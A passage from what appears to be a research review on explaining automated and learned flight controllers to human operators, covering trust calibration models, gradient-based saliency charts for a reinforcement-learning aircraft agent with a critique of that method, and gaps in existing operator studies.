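Operators also adjust their reliance as they gain experience. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models this process with ACT-R, the theory of memory that COGLE used to imitate its drones. In the task, people searched an aerial image for a target and chose between two helpers. An automated assistant pointed to a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The display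 could show how many sensors the assistant had used and how old their data were.

The model estimated the assistant's reliability from its memory of earlier outcomes, and its estimates resembled the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience. The theory implies that operators can learn how much to rely on an explanation from its track record, provided they find out how the decisions turned out. It also implies that they will be slow to notice when familiar cues stop matching the machine's performance, as could happen if engineers retrain a controller without changing its display.

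### A learned agent in a simulated airspace

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, explain a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Their agent guides one aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide. The aircraft must reach the far side without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent turns it 5° left, turns it 5° right or keeps it flying straight. A small neural network estimates the value of each option.

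The explanation is a bar chart with one bar for each input, such as the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance to the target and the coordinates of the zone. The length of a bar depends on how quickly the highest action value changes with that input:

$$\text{saliency} = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s}$$

In the chart for a sample flight, the bars for the zone's coordinates were longest as the aircraft passed the zone, and the bar for distance to the target was longest near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its attention from safety to its goal. The chart doesn't establish that interpretation, though an air traffic controller would find it easy to follow.

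The formula measures what affects the expected score, which may not be what affects the choice. Suppose that being a mile closer to the target adds 10 points to the values of all three actions. The bar for distance will be long, though distance has no influence on whether the aircraft turns left. To explain a left turn instead of straight flight, the chart should show how the gap between the two values changes:

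$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\big[Q(s,\text{left}) - Q(s,\text{straight})\big]$$

The no-fly zone is also always in the same place, so the network could learn to avoid that part of the map without using the zone's coordinates. Training included no examples of how a different position should change the route, so long bars for those coordinates may only reflect arbitrary weights on inputs that never changed. An engineer could test whether the network uses the coordinates by moving the zone ten miles to one side and checking whether the aircraft's path moves with it.

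Mehmeti and colleagues evaluate the agent using its flight path and charts, and report no test with air traffic controllers. They call the work a first step and plan to add explanations based on separate parts of the reward and on altered situations.

They also report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes between explanations for developers building a system, for end users during operations, and for organisations handling oversight and maintenance afterwards. A chart of derivatives mostly suits the developers. Zou and Borst drew on EASA's 2023 AI roadmap when they separated operational information from details of the algorithm, and their controllers' answers suggest that this separation is sensible. However, the roadmap sets out EASA's plans and does not by itself place legal duties on anyone who builds a display.

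### Learned controllers and trained operators together

None of these studies tested explanations of a learned flight controller on trained operators. Mehmeti and colleagues used a learned flight controller but no operators. Zou and Borst recruited licensed air traffic controllers but used a conventional planner. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recruited underwater-vehicle professionals but used an expert's account of the vehicle. The experienced participants in the DroneResponse study watched drones that combined trained vision with written flight rules. COGLE used drones flown by AI pilots, but its participants are called only "users" in its published summary.

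The missing combination matters because the reason given for a learned controller's action may be false. Trained operators might use their knowledge of wind and terrain to spot the error, or that knowledge might make a false but plausible reason easier to believe.
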